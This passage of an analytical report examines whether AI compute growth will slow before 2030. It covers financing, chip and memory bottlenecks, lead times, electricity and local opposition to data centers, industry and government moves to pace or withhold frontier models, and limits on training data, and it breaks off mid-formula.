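Defenders of the boom reply that computing power is sold out, so if one buyer cut back, others would want the chips. Rising rents on old chips in the first half of 2026 support this, and Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity, an investment company, called demand robust in July. But this evidence doesn't establish that computing power is sold out, because some of that demand comes from AI companies spending investors' money. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity also suggests that CoreWeave's lenders wanted protection against weaker demand.

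There is more agreement that the largest companies can keep borrowing. JPMorgan estimated in August that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of investment-grade debt, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). At $450 billion a year, that would last almost four years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' computing power. By November, however, JPMorgan thought the debt markets were approaching their capacity.

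The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that scarcer capital could make the boom last longer by forcing companies to choose projects more carefully and build less unnecessarily. A pause would also give revenue more time to grow. Redwood estimates that a tenfold increase in revenue by 2030 requires growth of 78% a year. If slower construction allowed companies to reach the same revenue two years later, they would need only 47% a year. Oxford Economics adds that less construction would ease inflation and lower long-term interest rates, making the remaining projects cheaper to finance.

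A pause would help companies that can afford to wait, such as Microsoft, but neoclouds would still owe rent and interest. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could make lenders withdraw suddenly and turn the boom into a long bust. But Capital Economics expects a pullback to slow US growth without causing a recession if demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). In that case, hyperscalers would probably keep most of the advertising and cloud income that pays for about half of the build-out. If demand for AI services fell as well, they would have less money to invest and less reason to invest it.

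## The case that growth in computing power will slow without a crash

AI's computing power could grow much more slowly than it has even if nobody stops lending or investing. Part of the growth since 2022 came from one-time sources. Spending started low enough to multiply many times before it strained anyone's finances. AI chips took over factory capacity that had served phones and personal computers, and the leading AI companies took a growing share of those chips. As these sources run out, growth falls toward the rate at which manufacturers can build factories and improve their chips.

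### Growth that companies cannot repeat

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times as much. Another 90-fold increase would bring its spending to $3.6 trillion a year, more than four times all the hyperscalers' combined capital spending in 2026.

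A leading AI company can also grow faster than the industry by using a larger share of the world's AI chips:

growth in a company's compute = growth in the world's AI compute × growth in the company's share

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Adding xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably brings the total to just under half. The estimates are rough, partly because Google and Meta do not publish how much of their compute goes to their AI labs. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third.

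At the same growth rates, two companies that started with 20% of the world's supply of computing power would have over 80% after five years. If the five developers started with 45% between them, they would use all of it in less than three years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

You calculates that keeping up fourfold growth from then on would require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That is about 1% of the world's economic output, so three doublings would bring spending to about 8% by 2030. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically, so the money for more compute would depend on the transformation that the compute was supposed to produce.

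### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a chip factory, or fab, where lithography machines print circuit patterns on it with light. The machines for the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML. The fab turns the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

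A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips, even if the others have spare capacity. The shares below are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips.

| Component | Main makers | Share the four designers used in 2025 | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC, with about 90% | About 12% | Short |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Over 90% | Sold out |
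| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Over 90% | Tight but easing |

Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expanded its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. A bottleneck can therefore clear quickly, but packaging is a relatively easy one to clear because other companies, such as Amkor and Intel, can do some of the work.

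Memory then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that it will stay in short supply through 2027. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase went to HBM. Some of the extra memory was available because US export controls had cut off China, previously a major buyer, and the designers cannot gain that share a second time.

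Makers of ordinary memory could switch production to HBM, but the same factory space would produce much less memory. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, rising to nearly four times with the newest type. They calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Because HBM needs more wafer area, the factory space used for that memory would yield only about 20% to 27% more HBM. New AI chips also need more memory each. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as its predecessor, Rubin.

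Memory makers have little reason to switch production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because shortages have made ordinary memory about as profitable. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

### Why logic chips are becoming scarce

In 2025, AI chip designers could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers. That is becoming harder as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, a recent generation of manufacturing also used for phone and laptop chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI, including the processors and networking chips that support it, takes just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, that increase would give AI about 43% more wafers, but taking all the remaining output after 2027 would add only 16% more.

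AI chips can still take capacity from other manufacturing processes. TSMC expects its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, the next generation, to more than double in 2027, according to an account of its October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Some AI chips will move to that process, but so will phone chips.

TSMC already has more orders than it can fill. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The company cannot install more machines until it has more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which they operate. Chiam and colleagues expected in March that this would keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years. That is consistent with TSMC's plans to open new 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and another in Taiwan and one in Japan in 2028.

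TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, an increase of roughly 20% to 45%. AI computing power has been growing far faster than that, so better chips and a larger share for AI would have to make up much of the difference. In July, TSMC foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion because it orders equipment well in advance, but by October it described equipment supply as tight.

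TSMC was also slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Caution makes sense for a chipmaker because a fab has to stay busy for many years to repay its cost. TSMC has sent teams to check whether American data centers are being built on schedule and have enough power. This caution makes a crash less damaging for TSMC, but it also slows the growth of AI's chip supply while demand is strong.

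### The risk of relying on Taiwan

TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. Its planned investment in Arizona has reached $265 billion, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. The world will therefore rely on Taiwan for most advanced chips for years.

A war or a blockade could cut off that supply. The island's factories also depend on imported materials and the local power grid. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that new fabs are putting pressure on the grid as Taiwan phases out nuclear power, and that TSMC has warned that conflict in the Middle East could raise the cost of specialized chemicals and gases.

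Losing Taiwan's output would stop growth abruptly, although chips already in data centers would keep working. If the world's stock of AI computing power had been expected to grow 2.5-fold in a year and no new chips arrived, it would end the year at 40% of the expected level. Existing chips would become more valuable, so their owners might do well even while buyers faced a shortage. Replacing the lost fabs would take several years, and their experienced staff would also be hard to replace.

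### Longer lead times

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute will grow more slowly as projects get larger because larger projects take longer. They define lead time as the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying the model. Their estimates for each size of investment are:

| What a developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
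| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From this they derive a rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, which they estimated was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

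The delay is five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, because the delays add up if a developer waits for the results of each expansion before starting the next. At a year per tenfold increase, each 2.2-fold increase adds about four months, so if the first expansion takes 12 months, the next takes 16, the one after that 20, and so on. Starting in mid-2025, compute then passes $1 trillion in late 2034, close to Edelman and Ho's date.

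Investors proceed in such steps because they do not know what a much larger model will earn. Spending $100 billion first, rather than $1 trillion at once, puts a tenth as much money at risk and lets them learn whether to continue, but they have to wait between steps. Edelman and Ho point out that under GATE, an economic model they doubt, the best choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, whereas investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's Sam Altman sought $7 trillion in 2024.

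However, investors do not always wait for returns before committing more money. Anthropic, for example, orders compute a year or more ahead, before it has seen what earlier orders earn. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that better benchmarks could also help investors predict returns before a model is on sale.

Edelman and Ho are also unsure about the lead times. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take about two years. Lead times could also shorten if governments provided money up front or developers sought permits before they had funding. Edelman and Ho allow that a tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although their main estimate is a year. In the calculation above, eight months per tenfold increase gives a trillion-dollar cluster in mid-2033, and four months gives early 2032. The five-year delay is therefore sensitive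 to the lead time added per tenfold increase, which nobody has measured well.

Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can build a data center quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a fab in four months, because xAI filled it with chips that fabs could already make. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The planning must have begun before the announcement, and TSMC already has factories and staff nearby. Even so, the four to five years in the table may be too long for an experienced manufacturer that is extending an established site. A new manufacturing process takes longer. Wei says there are "no shortcuts" and puts development, construction and the increase to full production at five to seven years.

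### Nesov's compute argument

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of training systems, the groups of chips that developers use to train their largest models. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) separates the growth of such a system into two parts:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would be about 160 times as much computing power as four years earlier, or growth of 3.55 times a year. Computing power per dollar grows only about 1.4 times a year, so most of the growth comes from spending.

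The Abilene system was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept rising 2.35-fold a year, its successors would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure unlikely unless AI became a transformative commercial success first. If spending on training systems then stopped growing, their computing power would grow only through the 1.4-fold annual improvement in compute per dollar.

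Nesov describes this as growth 3.7 times slower, meaning that compute takes 3.7 times as long to double. Compute doubles about every 7 months if it grows 3.55 times a year, but every 25 months if it grows 1.4 times a year. Nesov projects a 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028. At the slower rate, another increase of that size would take until about 2050.

That date applies only if spending does not grow at all. The table below uses Nesov's figure for compute per dollar and varies the growth in spending.

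| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time | Time to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 3.55x | 7 months | 6 years |
| 50% | 2.1x | 11 months | 10 years |
| 10% | 1.54x | 19 months | 18 years |
| None | 1.4x | 25 months | 23 years |

Several banks and research firms expect spending on AI infrastructure to grow by around 10% in 2028. If spending on training systems grew at the same rate, most of the slowdown Nesov describes would happen without any fall in spending. At 50% growth, the slowdown would be much milder.

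One commenter objected that flat spending would force Nvidia to accept lower profit margins, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing those margins would cut a system's cost by 60% at most, a one-time reduction that would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter started from chip factories instead of budgets, and guessed that AI chip production would keep growing 1.3-fold a year while the chips improved 1.2-fold. Computing power would then grow 1.56-fold a year, which is growth 2.8 times slower than the recent pace. Both approaches imply a severe slowdown once spending levels off, but when that will happen remains uncertain.

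The amounts that Nesov found hard to believe look less extreme now. Hyperscalers are spending about $800 billion in 2026, so a $140 billion system would take less than a fifth of one year's total, though a $770 billion system would take almost all of it. This suggests that spending could support Nesov's trend until 2028, but that the trend would be harder to sustain by 2030.

### What the growth rates show so far

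People who expect a slowdown and people who deny it can each cite a current growth rate, because the available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Growth per year | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6x in 2023, about 2.5x since 2024 | Whether the world's supply is slowing |
| Computing power of the largest data center | About 3.3x since August 2024 | Whether lead times are delaying the biggest sites |
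| Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic | 3x and 4x | Whether the leading companies are outgrowing the industry |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6x in the latest year | How much work the chips can do for customers |

The fall from 6x to 2.5x is the best evidence that early growth was exceptional. ChatGPT had just created a rush for Nvidia's H100, and sales could multiply from a small base. But this fall came before Edelman and Ho or Nesov made their predictions, so it does not confirm them. Growth has been roughly steady since then. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Its figures do not yet include sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

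Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which counts against a strong effect from lead times so far. Spending by the leading companies also counts against it. Edelman and Ho started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI and expected it to slow, but OpenAI's compute spending has since been growing about threefold a year. Some of the extra money paid for higher chip rents, so compute grew less than spending did.

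Lead times might still matter more later. The leading developers can rent a larger share of existing chips without waiting for a new fab, so they can keep growing quickly until they have used up that reserve. Companies also planned the largest data centers of 2026 at least a year earlier. Nesov's predicted slowdown is still untested, since it is due only after 2027 to 2029.

The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents is consistent with the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that its index of this capacity takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Agents work with long texts, and newer chips have improved especially fast at moving the large amounts of data this requires. Plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The higher figure is therefore relevant to how many customers AI companies can serve, and so to their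 revenue, as well as to reinforcement learning, in which models make many attempts. It is much less relevant to how fast developers can scale up the rest of training, and it is not evidence of how quickly TSMC can build fabs.

Even this capacity may not be enough. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI expects the resulting shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. High prices would give chipmakers a strong reason to expand, but new fabs would still take years to open. Growth in compute could therefore slow while AI companies earned more than ever.

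The mildest slowdown could happen without any change in the industry's overall growth. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of it, their growth will fall from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, and their compute will double every nine months instead of every six. You's estimates suggest that this could happen before the end of the decade. Growth as slow as 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year would also require spending to level off. You does not expect progress to stop even then, because companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

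## Electricity shortages, public opposition and government limits

Utilities can take years to supply enough electricity to the sites where companies want to install new AI chips, and in 2026 many American communities voted to keep data centers out. Governments and AI companies could also deliberately slow AI down, even with plenty of chips and power.

### Why electricity runs short locally first

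The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI sites account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

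Supplying the extra 515 terawatt-hours a year would take about 59 large nuclear reactors running nonstop, at about 1 gigawatt each. That is a lot of capacity to build in five years, but the extra electricity is less than 2% of the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours the world uses annually. If developers could get power wherever they wanted it, electricity would hardly limit AI this decade.

A data center draws all its power at one place, so the local utility has to check whether its lines can carry the load. The utility may then need a new substation, with large transformers that manufacturers build to order, and sometimes a new transmission line or power plant. The developer also needs permits. If any of these is missing, the project is delayed, even if a neighboring state has power to spare.

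The IEA expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment to limit data center growth. It found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that developers will not build all of them. Some of the excess is probably not real demand, because developers often apply to several utilities for a single data center.

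### How much power the largest training runs will need

xAI's Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Its computing equipment can draw an estimated 946 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

In the white paper *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund, forecast that the largest single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They work out how fast the power needed will grow from three other trends:

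growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in length of run)

In the forecast, training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. Power demand grows more slowly because the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year and training runs have been getting longer. But many runs already last over 100 days and companies want results sooner, so the forecast allows run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. With middle values, power demand grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year. The full forecast range is 2.2 to 2.9, and the low end matches the historical trend.

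A 4-gigawatt run would use most of the output of Vogtle in Georgia, the largest nuclear plant in the United States, and a 16-gigawatt run would need about three and a half plants that size. If the power of the largest site doubled every year from Colossus 2's level, it would reach 4 gigawatts in autumn 2028 and 16 gigawatts in autumn 2030. The low end of the forecast therefore looks achievable, and companies have already announced sites of several gigawatts. The high end is much less certain. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model in detail whether utilities could supply that much power, and in a 2024 study Epoch AI estimated that a single site could get only 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030.

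AI also needs electricity for more than training runs. Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030. They assume that half of it will be in the United States, which had about 5 gigawatts when they wrote. The IEA seems to expect less. Three quarters of its projected increase is 386 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 44 gigawatts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because data centers rarely run at full capacity and the IEA's increase comes on top of existing AI sites. But slower growth in the IEA's projection would make sense, because it takes grid delays into account, while the Epoch AI and EPRI projection is based largely on chip production and spending.

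### Ways around the grid

Developers can afford to pay a lot to get power sooner. The 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example costs $41 billion per gigawatt, including $28 billion for computing equipment. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month costs about $470 million. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $530 million a year. A developer with chips ready to install would therefore lose less by paying twice the normal price for a year than by waiting more than five weeks for cheaper power.

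**On-site gas.** A developer can burn gas at the site instead of waiting for a grid connection, as xAI did at its first Colossus site in Memphis. If a gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, it adds about 6% to the cost of the campus. Delays come from waiting for turbines, pipelines and air-pollution permits. Small turbines are usually available sooner but burn more fuel for the same power. A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines in case some fail. Residents also object to the exhaust, as they did in Memphis.

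**Batteries** can charge when the grid has spare power and run a data center when it doesn't. Four hours of storage for a 1-gigawatt site would cost $1 billion at $250 per kilowatt-hour. But batteries don't generate power, so they can't make up for a shortage that lasts for days.

**Flexible demand.** Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, such as hot afternoons, so a data center that cuts back during those hours can connect without new power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated that US grids could add 76 gigawatts of demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. A training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, but customers will notice if a model stops answering. The estimate covers whole regional grids, so a particular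 site could still lack a power line or a transformer.

A company that can't get enough power at one site can split training across more than one campus, as Google DeepMind has already done. The campuses have to keep exchanging updates to the same model, which requires fast fiber links and can leave chips waiting for data. Training uses only about a third of AI's power. Another third goes to answering users, which is easier to move because data centers can do it wherever they find power.

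**Building abroad** gives developers more grids to choose from, but foreign grids can be full too, as the projects in Denmark and Finland show. Gulf states have energy and money, but American companies need export licenses to send the best chips there. A foreign site also takes time to build and leaves valuable models under another government's jurisdiction.

None of these is expensive compared with the chips, so electricity shortages are more likely to delay individual sites than to stop growth altogether. The risk is greater if many developers want the same turbines and transformers, because paying more then gets one buyer's equipment delivered sooner by making others wait longer.

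### How voters turned against data centers

Money is less useful against local opposition to data centers. A tracker had counted 28 local measures on data centers by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later (Lansing 2026, *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*). The count includes mild regulations as well as moratoriums (temporary bans), so it overstates how many places are closed to developers. But by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land.

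In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and voted against data centers on all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where five towns approved outright bans and four banned any data center that uses more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what Colossus 2 can draw. Several of the Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

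A ban in one small town has little effect on the national total. Governors matter more, because they oversee some of the agencies that issue permits and can influence tax incentives. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) counted 34 winning candidates for governor, of whom 12 support a ban or moratorium and 20 support regulation or conditions. But data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

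In July, before the vote, New York's governor ordered a pause of up to a year on new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026); Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026)). At the time, large electricity users in the state, including data centers, were seeking connections for more than 12 gigawatts.

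The table shows where New York and eight other states stood in early December. The details on Oregon and Virginia come from DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. Those on Washington come from Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026), and those on New York's new bill come from Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

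| State | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on new sites above 50 megawatts | In force; a bill with strict rules is on its way to the governor |
| Oregon | Pause on state environmental permits | Requested by the governor, after a ban on projects involving state land |
| Maine | Statewide moratorium | Vetoed in 2026; the next governor wants a pause |
| Texas | Moratorium until the legislature can pass restrictions | Governor-elect's campaign position |
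| Georgia | Pause on construction | Governor-elect's campaign position |
| Wisconsin | Moratorium and an end to a sales tax exemption | Governor-elect's campaign position |
| New Hampshire | Temporary pause in the 2027 budget | Governor's proposal |
| Virginia | Three-year moratorium | State senator's proposal |
| Washington | Tighter regulation | Backed by the governor |

Most of the new governors take office in January, and many of their promises will need a legislature's approval. Two days after the election, Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, was already discussing milder measures, such as making developers disclose their water and energy use.

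The federal government is further from imposing a ban. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Its sponsors want data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they require, so that households don't have to. But the bill would only direct states to consider federal standards (Roll Call, 2026, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*). ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Such a law could help developers, who can easily afford grid upgrades, by removing one of the main reasons people oppose data centers.

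Lansing expects the next Congress to debate a national moratorium. Democrats will control both chambers, but only 16% of the winning congressional candidates that Data Center Watch had counted support any ban or moratorium, even a local one. President Trump, who supports the industry, could also veto a bill.

Analysts told CBS News that the new governors would probably slow construction (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). The size of the slowdown would depend on which states act. A developer that can't build in one county can try another, but would have to find land and join a new queue for power. Moving would be harder if Texas and Georgia, where many companies want to build, both paused new projects at once. Most data centers due to open in 2027 are already under construction, so new limits would have most of their effect from 2028, when many analysts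 expect spending growth to slow anyway.

### Calls to slow AI down

Some of the people building AI also want to be able to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for a pause.

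On September 12 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the July statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The plan has three steps:

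1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started the first step, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). This makes later promises easier to check but doesn't itself slow anything. The second step needs government help, partly because competitors that agree to limit their products may break competition law. The third looks distant. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

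Progress did not visibly slow in the weeks that followed. METR's October assessment of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment came only a month after Amodei's essay, too soon to tell whether Anthropic meant to slow down, but a real slowdown would have to offset that speedup.

### Holding back a release and stopping development

The US government already has some control over when the public gets new models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto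 AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Companies may choose to hold back their own models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought training should stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

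A model that a company keeps internal can still help to build the next one. A company could reach the Superhuman AI Researcher on schedule without releasing it, and outsiders might think AI had stalled. Transformative AI would still be delayed, because a model that only its developer uses cannot change the whole economy. The company would also lose revenue that could have paid for more compute.

| What happens | What stops or shrinks | What can continue |
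|---|---|---|
| A company withholds a model | Public use of that model | Training, internal use and chip purchases |
| Developers pause training | Work on more capable models | Existing products, safety research and chip purchases |
| An AI winter | Investment, hiring and new construction | Use of existing models and chips |

A pause delays AI but differs from a winter because the money and staff can stay in place. Suppose developers stop training larger models for a year but keep buying chips, so that their compute still grows fourfold. When they resume, they can train a model as large as the one they would have trained by then anyway. They will lack the lessons from the models they skipped, but they may make up some of the lost time. After a year-long winter, they would have fewer new chips and would have to raise money and rebuild teams before they could catch up.

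A long pause could still turn into an AI winter. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments that its current revenue could not cover, and its investors expect revenue to grow several times over. If it could not offer better models for years, its existing products might not earn enough to meet those commitments, and lenders willing to wait out a short pause could stop financing new chips.

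## Whether training data and automatic feedback will run short

Developers with enough chips and electricity still need training data, which until recently was mostly text that people had written. The supply of web text grows only about 3% a year, while the compute that developers use to train on it grows fourfold a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers can get more out of the text they have in several ways, and they rely increasingly on tasks that a computer can check, for which a model produces its own training material. The scarce input then becomes feedback on whether the work is good, which is easy to get for code and proofs but hard to get for most jobs.

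### How much human text there is

A study by Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text in three steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion.
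2. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, which leaves about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens.
3. A model can usefully read the same text more than once, which makes it worth two to five times as much.

The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that developers would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Paying people to write more would barely help. They calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

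Their forecast assumed that training sets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the forecast implied that the largest sets would reach 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reached the 2025 figure, with 36 trillion and 40 trillion. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports only 33 trillion for the larger of its two models, well under half the forecast for 2026 and about a ninth of the stock.

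This is weak evidence that the growth has stopped. DeepSeek's figures imply that it trained the model with about 1e25 FLOP, a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so a small compute budget might explain the small training set. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish the sizes of their training sets. If the largest sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, close to the study's median.

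Progress could continue for a while after that, because developers can train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to multiplying compute by up to 100 before they level off. That equals a little over three years of fourfold annual growth, though developers would need more compute than usual to achieve those gains.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need more text

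The 2028 date assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Compute depends on the active parameters, those that a token passes through, so a developer can train a model with many more total parameters using the same compute. But each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, which may help explain why these models need more text.

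*Slowdown After 2028*, the essay in which Nesov predicted slower growth in compute, also works out how much more. Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens. If the best training run uses k tokens per active parameter, then:

tokens = √(k × compute ÷ 6)

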